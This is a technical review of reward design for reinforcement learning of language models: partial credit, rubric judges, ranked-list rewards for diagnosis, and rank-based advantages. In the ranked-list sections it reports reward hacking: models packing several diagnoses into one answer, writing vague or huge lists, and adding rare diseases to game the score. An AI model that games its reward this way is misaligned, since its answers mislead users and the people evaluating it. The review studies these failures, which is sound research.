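If the reward for passing is larger than the range of the reward model's scores, errors in those scores can't lift a failing program above a passing one. But in groups where every program fails, those scores alone determine which programs the algorithm reinforces. As with novelty bonuses, giving the scores a small weight doesn't reduce their influence in these groups if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

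### Why the results for code disagree

Nearly all of these studies include a matched binary run, so the lack of a fair baseline doesn't explain why their results differ. The main exception is the trillion-parameter run by Mehta and colleagues. Several other conditions do vary between the studies.

Whether partial credit helps probably depends most on how often the model succeeds before training. Sun and colleagues' model had no successes at the start, while the model in Li and colleagues' main comparison had many. Fu and colleagues' experiment seems to fall in between. Training with binary rewards barely improved their model, which suggests that it rarely got a useful signal.

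Training time also affects which method looks better. Li and colleagues saw an early lead for the pass rate, but it later faded, and their two-stage variant brought no lasting gain either. The runs by Su and colleagues and by Mehta and colleagues lasted only about 100 steps. A short run favors the method that learns faster, which can be what matters in practice if compute is limited, but it doesn't show which method leads to the better final model.

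The successful designs also don't use a plain pass rate alone for the whole run. Zhang and colleagues reserved most of the reward for perfect programs, Wang and colleagues reweighted the tests and kept a binary reward, and Fu and colleagues stopped counting passed tests at the first failure. When Wang and colleagues tried the plain pass rate alone, it did worse than binary reward, much as it had for Mistral. The negative results are therefore evidence against grading by plain pass rate alone, not against all partial credit.

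Wang et al. and Fu et al. also let the model revise its programs. A nearly correct program is more useful when the model can build on it in another attempt, although revision didn't make the plain pass rate work well in Wang et al.'s experiments.

These positive results measure pass@1 or the outcome of a series of revisions. They show that well-designed partial credit can make a model more accurate, but not whether it helps the model find a wider range of solutions. Li and colleagues measured pass@16 and found that using the plain pass rate as the reward did slightly worse than binary reward.

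### Judging a wrong answer by its effect on the model

Partial credit for a failed answer helps only if making that answer more likely also makes correct answers more likely. Li and colleagues found that pass rates measure this effect poorly. *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from the model itself, which also works for math problems without tests.

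For each token in a response, they compute how the model's last internal activations would have to change to make that token more likely. The average over all tokens is a vector $\Phi_i$, which roughly summarizes the direction in which training on response $i$ would push the model. The calculation needs only numbers that the model produces anyway, so it adds little cost. Each response then gets a novelty score

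$$\nu_i = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\cos^2(\Phi_i, \Phi_j)}, \qquad w_{ij} \propto e^{r_j}$$

where $r_j$ is 1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one. Correct responses therefore count about 7.4 times as much as wrong ones in the comparison. The final reward is $r_i(1 + \lambda\bar\nu_i)$, where $\bar\nu_i$ is the novelty score rescaled within the group and $\lambda$ sets its influence.

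With $\lambda = 1$, a correct response earns between 1 and 2, and earns more if its direction is unusual. A wrong response earns between −1 and −2, and the penalty is mildest when its direction is similar to those of the other responses, especially the correct ones. Liang and colleagues treat such a response as a near-miss that still contains useful reasoning.

The formula has two weaknesses. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so a wrong answer that would push the model in exactly the opposite direction from the correct ones counts as similar to them. Also, when every response in the group is wrong, the formula penalizes the most typical mistake least. After the group mean is subtracted, training would then make that mistake more likely, whereas a novelty bonus would make it less likely.

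Liang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on 7,500 MATH problems. On AIME 2025, their method raised the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 10.0% with GRPO to 20.1%, and its pass@16 from 32.5% to 45.0%. An entropy bonus alone reached 16.1% and 41.5%, so making the output more random could achieve much of the gain. For the smaller model, pass@1 rose from 4.6% to 7.5% and pass@16 from 22.2% to 24.8%. The method combines the bonus for unusual correct answers with the leniency towards near-misses, so these results don't show how much the leniency contributed.

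### Partly right answers to factual questions

Token F1 is a common graded score for short answers. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Barack Hussein Obama", the answer "Barack Obama" gets 0.8, while an exact-match reward gives it 0. But token F1 can also give credit to a wrong answer, such as 0.5 for "4.7 million" when the right answer is "4.2 million".

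*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) compared token F1 and exact match as rewards for training a 3-billion-parameter model to use a search engine and a Python interpreter. It changed only the reward and evaluated both trained models by exact match. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model trained with token F1 scored 48.2 and the one trained with exact match scored 48.0.

The near-tie combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. Token F1 raised the score from 40.4 to 41.6 on HotpotQA and from 21.1 to 22.9 on MuSiQue, two sets of factual questions that take several searches. It lowered the score on grade-school math and on questions about financial tables, where one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. Partial credit helped on tasks where an answer that shares words with the reference is nearly right.

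The training algorithm may also have made partial credit less useful. Kumar and colleagues used a form of PPO, whose baseline doesn't come from the group's rewards. A question on which every attempt fails can therefore still produce an update, even without partial credit to make the attempts' rewards differ.

### Predicting one of several plausible words

Some tasks have more than one right answer, but the training data records only one. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text about Mary, who works in a hospital with patients and other medical staff, that ends with "Mary is a". The next word in the data is "nurse", but "doctor" would fit as well. A model that reasons its way to "doctor" gets no credit under an exact-match reward.

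Shen and colleagues instead ask the model to describe what kinds of words could come next. A second language model, which stays unchanged during training, reads the description without the original text and predicts the next word. The reward is the probability this second model assigns to the actual next word, so a description that narrows the options without settling on one still earns some reward.

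They compared this with exact-match training on about 45,000 examples and tested the models on ten reasoning benchmarks. The average scores work out as follows:

| Starting model | Before training | Exact-match reward | Probability as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.7% | 66.4% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.1% | 61.5% | 68.2% |

The soft reward mostly avoided the damage that exact-match training caused. But the difference may come partly from the task, because the exact-match version asked the model to commit to a single word, while the soft-reward version asked it to describe the possibilities.

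Using a probability as the reward also doesn't remove the incentive to favour the most likely answer. Suppose the next word is "nurse" in 60% of such texts and "doctor" in 40%. A description that leads the scorer to give "nurse" a probability of $q$ and "doctor" $1-q$ has an average reward of $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$. Fan found the same problem in pass@1. Shen and colleagues saw some descriptions shrink to a short list of words or a wordy version of one favoured answer. They added a penalty for moving the scorer's prediction too far from the one it makes after reading the original text. With the penalty, the Qwen average rose to 70.8%, and human evaluators found that the descriptions covered a broader range of words.

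### Scoring open-ended answers with rubrics

For open-ended requests, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. The reward can be the share of criteria that a response meets, or 1 only if it meets them all. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared both for instruction following, along with an even mix of the two:

| Rubric reward | Score on the AdvancedIF benchmark |
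|---|---|
| All criteria or nothing | 58.1 |
| Half all-or-nothing, half share of criteria | 55.7 |
| Share of criteria met | 53.6 |

*AdvancedIF* suggests that the strict reward makes the model attend to every criterion, which is also what the benchmark measures. That fits the experiments by Shang and colleagues, in which partial credit could leave a model following only the easier of two instructions. The strict reward's advantage might shrink or reverse on a test that gives credit for meeting most criteria.

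The other suggested reason is that judging each criterion separately adds noise. This is less convincing, because the judge's errors also add noise to an all-or-nothing reward. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on each of eight criteria. A perfect response gets the full all-or-nothing reward 43% of the time, and a response with one fault gets it 5% of the time. If the reward is instead the share of criteria judged as met, the two responses average 0.9 and 0.8, with a typical error of about 0.11. Relative to the noise, the two rewards separate the responses about equally well.

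Judges that give a single overall score are noisy too. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter model rate eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10, and repeated every rating 16 times. They measured how well the 16 rankings agreed on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The median was 0.61, but they would want at least 0.9 for stable training. In extreme cases, the same response could get a 2 in one rating and a 10 in another.

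One bad rating can distort a whole group under GRPO. If four responses score 6 and four score 7, their advantages are −1 and +1. If the judge mistakenly scores one of the 6s as a 1, the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 1.9, and the advantage gap between the remaining 6s and the 7s shrinks from 2 to 0.53.

Patel and colleagues therefore turn the score into a series of pass/fail rewards, one for each possible mark. Each response either reaches mark $k$ or doesn't, and its advantage is the sum over all marks:

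$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[r_i \ge k] - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the share of the group that reaches mark $k$, $\sigma_k$ is the corresponding standard deviation, and $w_k$ is a weight. A mark that all or none of the responses reach contributes nothing. In the example, the mistaken rating changes the results for marks 2 to 6 but not for mark 7, so with equal weights the gap between the 6s and the 7s stays at 2. The misjudged response still gets a very low advantage. The better of two weighting schemes limits this by giving less weight to marks below the group's median. It also emphasizes marks that about half the group reaches.

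With this scheme, Qwen2.5-7B's average over three benchmarks rose from 0.469 to 0.481 under GRPO, and from 0.445 to 0.460 under MaxRL, which divides by the mean instead of the standard deviation. Under MaxRL, the scheme with one rating per response also won more comparisons (57.2%) than the ordinary method with a majority vote over 16 ratings (54.6%). All these runs used the same 10-point scores, so they show that it matters how a trainer processes graded scores, but they don't show whether graded scores work better than a single pass mark.

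## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for where the right answer stands in its list?

A ranked list lets a model commit to a first choice without dropping the alternatives. OpenAI used a ranking task to introduce reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2024. Each of about 1,100 training examples described a patient with a rare genetic disease, including which symptoms were present and absent. The model, o1-mini, had to list the genes that might be responsible, with the most likely first. A list scored 1 if the true gene came first, and the score fell gradually towards zero for lower positions. In the example OpenAI showed, the true gene came second and the list scored about 0.7.

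On about 200 test cases, fine-tuning raised the share with the right gene in first place from 17% to 31%. The larger o1 model reached 25%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains*, the fine-tuned model named the right gene somewhere in its list in up to 45% of cases. The demonstration didn't include a run with a pass/fail reward, so it doesn't show whether the credit for lower positions helped.

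### An open recreation

The blog post *Recreating OpenAI’s reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models* makes that comparison on a related task. The prompt names a disease and the genes in a region of DNA linked to it, and the model ranks those genes. One run used as its reward the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the right gene, or 0 if the gene is missing. The other gave a reward of 1 if the right gene came first and 0 otherwise. Both runs trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on about 600 examples.

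The model put the right gene first in 50% of about 270 test examples when trained with the reciprocal-rank reward and in 48% when trained with the first-place reward, which is not a significant difference. The reciprocal-rank version kept the right gene near the top more often, and this difference was significant for the top five or more positions. A first-place reward does not train the model to order the rest of its list well.

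GRPO may help explain the tie for first place. If the right gene comes first in some of a group's lists and second in the rest, the rewards are 1 and 0.5, which GRPO turns into the same advantages as 1 and 0. The two schemes therefore differ only in groups where the gene is sometimes missing or ranked below second, or where it never comes first.

Much of the improvement over the untrained model came from answering before running out of tokens. The untrained model scored 24%, partly because in 36% of examples it ran out of tokens before listing any genes. Asking it to reason in 200 words or less raised its score to 38%, an increase more than half as large as the gain from training.

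### What the reward pays for

Suppose a model considers three diagnoses, A, B and C, and believes they have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If those beliefs are accurate, the list in order of belief has an average reciprocal rank of

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.717$$

The table compares this with other responses and rewards:

| Response | First place only | Reciprocal rank | Anywhere in the list |
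|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 0.717 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | 0.517 | 1 |

A reward for including the right answer anywhere encourages the model to keep alternatives but not to order them. Reciprocal rank encourages both. If $p_i$ is the model's belief in the item at position $i$, swapping that item with the next one changes the average reward by

$$\frac{p_{i+1} - p_i}{i(i+1)}$$

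The swap raises the expected reward only if the lower item is more likely to be right, so the best order ranks answers by the probability the model assigns them, highest first. The incentive to get the order right weakens quickly further down the list. In the example, swapping the top two diagnoses lowers the expected reward by 0.1, while swapping the bottom two lowers it by less than 0.02.

Reciprocal rank also rewards longer lists. Adding a new candidate at position $n$ raises the average reward by $p/n$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that candidate being right. This gain may be tiny, but it is never negative, so an ideal policy would list every diagnosis with any chance of being right. The incentive is stronger when the reward is for including the right answer anywhere in the list, because the same addition then raises the average reward by the full $p$.

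A model can earn a lot by guessing under a rank-based reward. If it lists eight candidates from the prompt in random order, the right answer's reciprocal rank averages 0.34. OpenAI advises developers to choose tasks on which a lucky guess can't earn a higher reward, because guessing makes the training signal noisy.

### Ranked lists for medical questions

*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat et al., 2025) compared several of these rewards on medical questions. A January 2026 revision is titled *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models*. The researchers converted multiple-choice exam questions into open-ended ones and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using eight rollouts per question. They trained one version of the model on multiple choice, one on single short answers and three on ranked lists.

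Two of the list rewards compared each item's text with the reference answer. One paid 1 for a match anywhere and the other paid the reciprocal rank. The third also paid the reciprocal rank, but GPT-4.1 mini judged whether an item meant the same as the reference. The team tested each version in all three answer formats and averaged over four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini judging the open-ended answers:

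| Training reward | Multiple choice | Single answer | Right answer in list | Mean reciprocal rank | Items per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% | 0.331 | 2.4 |
| Multiple choice | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% | 0.330 | 2.3 |
| Single answer | 36.8% | 25.2% | 3.6% | 0.028 | 3.0 |
| Anywhere in list | 22.4% | 19.0% | 56.6% | 0.403 | 5.9 |
| Reciprocal rank | 18.2% | 21.9% | 61.6% | 0.449 | 17.0 |
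| Reciprocal rank with judge | 20.5% | 30.4% | 60.9% | 0.487 | 4.5 |

All three list rewards taught the model to include the right answer more often. The evidence that the reciprocal-rank reward improved the order is weaker, because mean reciprocal rank also rises when more lists contain the answer. Among lists that did contain it, the average reciprocal rank was 0.73 with the reciprocal-rank reward and 0.71 with the anywhere reward. The team repeated both runs with five other starting models, and the reciprocal-rank reward gave the higher average every time, by 0.02 to 0.12. The reciprocal-rank reward therefore seems to teach some ordering, though often only a little.

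The version trained with a judge had the best mean reciprocal rank, with short lists. GPT-4.1 mini supplied both its training rewards and its test scores, which could have inflated the result. But a version trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge still had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.480 when scored by GPT-4.1 mini. The judge's instructions mattered more than the choice of judge. With a simpler prompt that lacked rules against evasive answers, the model learned to write vague or grouped answers, and its mean reciprocal rank fell to 0.262.

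The single-answer reward counted an answer as correct if the reference text appeared anywhere inside it, which unintentionally taught the model to pack several diagnoses into one answer. The test judge rejected such answers, and single-answer accuracy fell from 43.2% to 25.2%. The habit carried over to ranked lists, where a single item often contained several diagnoses.

List training also lowered single-answer accuracy in the main runs, but it raised that accuracy for all five other starting models with either text-matching reward. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the drop disappeared when the training prompt no longer told the model to reason before answering. Single-answer accuracy was then 44.5% with the anywhere reward and 46.2% with reciprocal rank, although multiple-choice accuracy fell to 13.0% and 10.4%. The model trained on lists with supervised fine-tuning did far worse. It kept writing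 lists when asked for one answer, and its single-answer accuracy was 1.2%.

### Lists that grow too long

The reciprocal-rank model in the table wrote long lists of mostly different diagnoses, as expected from the incentive. Without the instruction to reason, the model trained with the anywhere reward wrote much longer lists, averaging 615 items, and its responses came close to the 8,192-token limit. With reciprocal rank and the same prompt, lists averaged 9.5 items. For four of the five other starting models, lists averaged more than 700 items with these rewards.

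The incentive to add candidates can't fully explain such lists, because many items were repeats, and neither reward credits or penalizes a repeated diagnosis. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that the models also became less likely to produce the token that ends a response. AlphaMed was the exception among the five models. It had already undergone reinforcement fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, which the team suggests kept its later training stable.

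Long lists also make comparisons misleading. Qwen3-4B trained with the anywhere reward included the right answer in its list 71.6% of the time, compared with 68.5% for Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini's lists averaged only 3.4 items, and its mean reciprocal rank was 0.589, compared with 0.406 for Qwen3-4B.

Penalizing extra text can cause the opposite problem. *Recreating OpenAI’s reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models* describes early attempts at the gene task with 3-billion-parameter models, in which the reward included a penalty for unnecessary text in the list. Llama 3.2 3B quickly learned to avoid the penalty by naming a single gene instead of ranking several.

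### A fixed list of six

*SkinFlow* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of length by asking the model for exactly six diagnoses of a skin condition from a photograph. The reward is a weight $w_i$ that depends on the position $i$ of the first correct diagnosis. The trainer can choose how much second place is worth relative to first, whereas reciprocal rank fixes it at half.

The full system also changes the part of the model that processes images and first trains it to describe skin conditions. The version without those additions best shows what diagnosis training with the position reward achieved. On 1,000 images from Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection, it put the right diagnosis first in 15.2% of cases, compared with 10.1% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and included it among its six diagnoses in 45.4%, up from 31.0%. There was no comparison run with a first-place reward,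 so it is unclear whether the position weights caused these gains.

### Trading position against length

Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, let the list length vary but build a cost for length into the reward. If the right diagnosis is at position $i$ in a list of $n$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

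The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the reward is spread over the positions. In a list of five, a right answer gets 0.71 in first place and 0.20 in second when $\tau = 0.8$, and 0.50 and 0.26 when $\tau = 1.5$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, a right answer gets a reward only in first place.

The rewards for all positions in a list add up to 1, so each extra item takes reward away from the others. The average reward is a weighted average of the model's beliefs, so it can't exceed the strongest one. With beliefs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a temperature of $\tau = 0.8$, naming one diagnosis earns 0.50 on average, two earn 0.46 and all three earn 0.44. At $\tau = 1.5$, the three-item list earns 0.40. Taken literally, this reward favours a single answer at every temperature, unlike reciprocal rank, which favours adding answers without limit.

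In practice, the lists stayed long, probably because shortening them barely raises the reward. If the model considers all its candidates equally likely, a list of any length earns the same reward on average. Even when the right diagnosis is first, cutting the list from ten items to five raises the reward by only 0.001 at $\tau = 0.8$ and 0.017 at $\tau = 1.5$. The prompt also asked for all plausible diagnoses, up to ten.

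Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 959 pathology cases. In the first turn, the model lists possible diagnoses and requests tests, and after seeing the results it makes a final diagnosis. The main version used the lower temperature for cases without test results and the higher one for cases with them. On 386 test cases, the results were:

| Reward | Right diagnosis in first list | Right final diagnosis in first place | Items in first list |
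|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.6 |
| $\tau = 0.8$ throughout | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.7 |
| $\tau = 1.5$ throughout | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.3 |
| $\tau = 0.8$, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.4 |

The binary reward was apparently given for a correct diagnosis anywhere in the list, which would explain why the lists nearly reached the maximum length. A constant temperature of 0.8 gave slightly shorter lists that contained the right diagnosis slightly more often. The higher temperature shortened the lists further, but more of them left out the right diagnosis. Changing the temperature between turns improved the final diagnosis by about 6 points, or roughly 22 cases. This result is promising but needs repeated runs to confirm it.

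Even with the length penalty, models still exploited the reward by adding rare diseases to every case or using labels broad enough to match many diseases. Hua and colleagues therefore subtract 0.3 when a diagnosis contradicts the facts of the case. They subtract the same amount when a diagnosis is so vague that it also matches most of the alternatives the original case report had ruled out.

### Variety within a list and across rollouts

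These studies measure variety within one response by the length of the list and how often it contains the right answer. None measures how much the lists differ between rollouts or reports pass@k for the first choice.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues came closest to checking whether the alternatives in a list were useful. They compared the judge-trained model's lists with expert annotations that allowed several valid answers per question. Of 1,149 questions, 233 had a list containing the benchmark's preferred answer, and another 43 had a list that missed it but contained another valid answer. For 133 of the 233, the list included every valid answer, but 78 of those 133 questions had only one valid answer.

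A model can put different answers in each list and still write the same list every time. In the earlier example, where 70% of similar-looking problems have answer A and the rest have answer B, a first-place reward favours always answering A. With reciprocal rank, the best policy always writes "A, B", so the user still sees B. But the first answer is still wrong on 30% of the problems, however many responses the user samples.

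Before a model settles on one list, lists could help it discover answers. If the model gives a single answer and names the right diagnosis 2% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has a 15% chance of including it. If the diagnosis appears somewhere in 20% of the model's lists, a group of eight has an 83% chance of including it, and a reciprocal-rank reward can then reinforce the lists that contain it. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that lists provide a denser signal because the model can try several answers at once. With their five other starting models, list training matched or beat multiple-choice training on single-answer questions, by up to 12 points. Those runs also differed in whether the training questions were open-ended, so the list reward may not account for the whole gain.

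## What changes when responses are scored by rank against each other?

GRPO already compares each response with the average of its group. Within-group ranking also discards the size of the gaps between scores, so a response that wins narrowly gets the same advantage as one that wins by a wide margin.

### Evolution strategies and Ranked Reward

The idea comes from evolution strategies, optimization methods that sample many candidate solutions, give each a "fitness" score, and shift the sampling distribution towards the better ones. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) uses an update much like the policy gradient, but replaces the fitness of the candidate in $k$-th place with a fixed weight $u_k$:

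$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \sum_{k} u_k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(z_k \mid \theta)$$

The exact weights mattered little as long as they followed the ranking. According to *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012), the motive for using ranks is that a few extreme values dominate the gradient when scores fluctuate wildly, and the search may then settle too early or become numerically unstable.

*Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) ranked an agent against its own past. The agent packed items into the smallest box it could, and its raw score was the size of an ideal box divided by the size of the actual one. The algorithm kept the last 250 scores and gave each new score a reward of +1 if it beat a chosen percentile of them and −1 if it fell short. The score to beat therefore rose as the agent improved. The algorithm broke ties at random, because an agent that always won ties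 could keep earning +1 without improving.

With ten items, training on wins and losses worked better than training on the raw scores, whichever percentile the team used. A perfect packing scored 1.0 and the next best 0.96, a gap that Laterre and colleagues suspect was too small to learn from. The 75th percentile worked best in training, but the 50th gave the best final results with 20 to 50 items. A clear weakness of the method is that it compares scores from different problems, so a good solution to a hard problem can count as a loss. Ranking responses to the same prompt avoids this.

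### Only the order counts

Any strictly increasing transformation of the reward, such as taking its logarithm, leaves the ranks and therefore the update unchanged. GRPO has a weaker version of this property. Adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number leaves its advantages unchanged, but stretching some gaps between rewards more than others changes them.

Ranking therefore limits the influence of outliers. Suppose a reward model scores eight responses 1 through 8. GRPO gives the second-best response an advantage of +1.09. If the reward model overrates the best response and scores it 40, the second-best response's advantage falls to −0.12, so training makes that response less likely even though its score hasn't changed. With advantages spaced evenly by rank, the second-best response gets +1.43 in both cases.

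Ranking discards the size of the gaps between scores, which loses useful information when the best response really is much better than the rest. For this reason, *HumorGen* (2026), which trains models to write jokes, at first kept GRPO-style advantages. Its scores came from Elo ratings, and the large gaps at the top reflected how strongly the judge preferred the best jokes.

### GOPO against GRPO

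Group ordinal policy optimization (GOPO), from Choi and colleagues, spaces advantages evenly by rank. With eight responses per prompt, the advantages from best to worst are +2, +1.43, +0.86, +0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2. GOPO keeps the rest of GRPO, including the clipping and the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The main argument for ignoring magnitudes is that reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of responses. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, add a mathematical reason. If $\delta$ is the preferred response's score minus the other's, the usual loss and its derivative are

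$$\mathcal{L} = \log(1 + e^{-\delta}), \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\delta} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta}} - 1 < 0$$

The derivative of the loss is negative for every finite gap, so training keeps widening the gap even after the model ranks the two responses correctly. How large the gap ends up therefore depends partly on how long training lasted. This argument assumes that people always agree on the better response. If 70% prefer one response and 30% the other, the average loss is lowest at a finite gap that reflects the 70/30 split, so the size of the gap carries some information.

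Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on summarizing Reddit posts and on open-ended chat. At matching training steps, GPT-5 judged pairs of responses on five criteria, and the response that won most of the criteria won the comparison. These are GOPO's win rates, averaged over three sampling temperatures, where 50% would be a tie:

| Starting model | Summaries, all checkpoints | Summaries, last checkpoint | Chat, all checkpoints | Chat, last checkpoint |
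|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 56% | 53% | 57% |

GOPO's lead is consistent but small. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, and its responses at that point were about as good as those of GRPO's final model.

### How much could a larger step explain?

GOPO's advantages are larger than GRPO's, which could make training faster whether or not ranks are a better signal. The ranks 1 to $G$ have a variance of $(G^2-1)/12$, and GOPO spaces its advantages $4/(G-1)$ apart around a mean of zero. The mean squared advantage is therefore

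$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 = \left(\frac{4}{G-1}\right)^2 \cdot \frac{G^2-1}{12} = \frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

The mean squared weight is exactly 1 in GRPO. In GOPO it is 1.71 for eight rollouts and 1.51 for 16, and it approaches 1.33 in very large groups. Choi and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the random part of the squared gradient is larger in GOPO by the same ratio. They also found that GOPO moved away from the starting model faster than GRPO did. *Natural Evolution Strategies* fixes the sum of the absolute weights so that changing the weights doesn't also change the effective learning rate.

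The square root of 1.71 is 1.31, so a typical GOPO advantage is about 31% larger. If progress were proportional to advantage size, GOPO would need 76% as many steps as GRPO. It needed about 50%, so by this rough estimate the larger advantages could explain about half of the saving. The true share depends on the optimizer. Adam, a common choice, largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size, although larger advantages would still weaken the drift penalty relative to the reward. A GRPO run with every advantage multiplied by 1.31 would show how much of the saving comes from larger advantages, but Choi and colleagues don't report one.

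Niu and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because they turn ranks into evenly spaced rewards between 0 and 1 and then apply GRPO's usual normalization, which brings the mean squared advantage back to 1. On a writing benchmark scored out of 100, using ranks instead of raw scores raised the score from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. Ranking therefore seems to help a little even without larger steps. Replacing the reward model with one trained to rank several responses together raised the score to 81.3, so the quality of the reward model mattered far more than the conversion to ranks.

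### Ranking when answers are right or wrong

With a binary reward, ranking adds almost nothing. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct and tied rollouts share their average rank, GOPO's formula gives only two values:

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{2(G-k)}{G-1}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{2k}{G-1}$$

These are exactly twice the RLOO advantages, so using RLOO and doubling its advantages would give the same update. A group in which every rollout fails still gives no signal unless the algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily. Equally bad answers would then get anything from +2 to −2 by chance.

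Ranking can make a difference only with a second criterion to separate the tied responses. Niu and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with relative rewards, or RLRR. It ranks correct answers above wrong ones, then favours shorter correct answers, and leaves the remaining order to a ranking model. For math and logic problems, the main variant adds a small bonus to the binary reward $r_i$:

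$$s_i = r_i + 0.1\,\tanh\left(\frac{G}{\text{rank}_i} - 1\right)$$

The bonus is at most 0.1, so a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one. It has little effect when a group contains both correct and wrong answers, but when all are correct or all are wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales it up to a full-sized signal. A clipping rule then keeps the advantage of correct answers from falling below −0.001 and that of wrong answers from rising above +0.001. When every answer is wrong, training therefore makes the lower-ranked ones less likely without noticeably reinforcing the best one.

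On eight math benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 55.4% accuracy with RLRR and 53.4% with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.9% with RLRR and 62.9% with GRPO. The gains on two sets of logic puzzles were larger, from 12.5% to 24.8% and from 54.3% to 64.8%.

Most of the gain from ranking may remain even when answers are judged only as correct or wrong. In another experiment, Niu and colleagues ranked correct answers above wrong ones but ordered the answers within each class at random. Average accuracy on four math benchmarks was 36.3% with GRPO, 37.5% with the random order and 38.0% with the ranking model. The random order therefore achieved about 70% of the ranking model's improvement over GRPO.

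The clipping rule could explain this result, if the random version also used it. In an all-correct group, clipping removes nearly all the negative advantages, so the update reinforces some correct answers and discourages almost none. In an all-fail group, the update only discourages wrong answers. Both kinds of update raise the success rate on problems the model sometimes solves, regardless of how responses are ranked within the group. RLRR would then mainly be recovering a correctness signal from groups that provide none under GRPO. The effect of group size fits this explanation. RLRR was 1 point ahead with eight rollouts per prompt, but the two methods tied at 55.4% with 16, where fewer groups are all correct or all wrong.

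*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) also puts correctness first but uses GOPO's evenly spaced advantages without such a clipping rule. A model that scores reasoning steps ranks the correct answers among themselves and the wrong answers among themselves. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is +2, and the best wrong answer's is +1.43. Three of the seven wrong answers have positive advantages, whereas a binary reward would give all seven −0.38.

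Despite this, G3PO scored higher than binary-reward GRPO on medical questions (65.2% to 62.7%) and on judging the risk of bias in clinical trials (59.5% to 57.7%). GOPO, which ranked answers by the scoring model alone, reached only 54.7% on the clinical trial task. That run had no information about correctness, so its result shows that leaving out a reliable check hurts accuracy, but provides little evidence about the effect of ranking itself.

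### Judges that compare responses

A language model judge can often compare two responses more reliably than it can score either one. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds the reward from such comparisons. In one version, the judge compares the responses in a group with each other, and each response's reward is proportional to its number of wins. The judge can vote several times on each pair, and if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the algorithm looks for an order that contradicts as few votes as possible.

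Wang and colleagues argue that gaps in reward should reflect gaps in quality, but win counts within a group don't do this when the judge is consistent, because the best of eight responses always has seven wins, the next has six, and so on down to zero. These scores are evenly spaced, like GOPO's ranks, and GRPO normalizes them to the usual size.

The other version compares each response with a fixed set of "anchor" responses from a reference model and counts how many it beats. Two responses of similar quality get similar rewards, and a response's reward no longer depends on the rest of its group. With eight responses and eight anchors, this takes 64 comparisons, while comparing every pair in the group takes 28. The anchor method needs fewer comparisons only with larger groups or fewer anchors.

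The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. Using the judge's stated probability of preferring a response as the reward gave 35.8%. Rewarding wins within the group gave 38.7%, and rewarding wins against anchors gave 39.4%. With eight votes per comparison, the two win-based scores rose to 40.0% and 41.3%. The probability method compared each response with only one other, so some of the improvement probably comes from judging more often.

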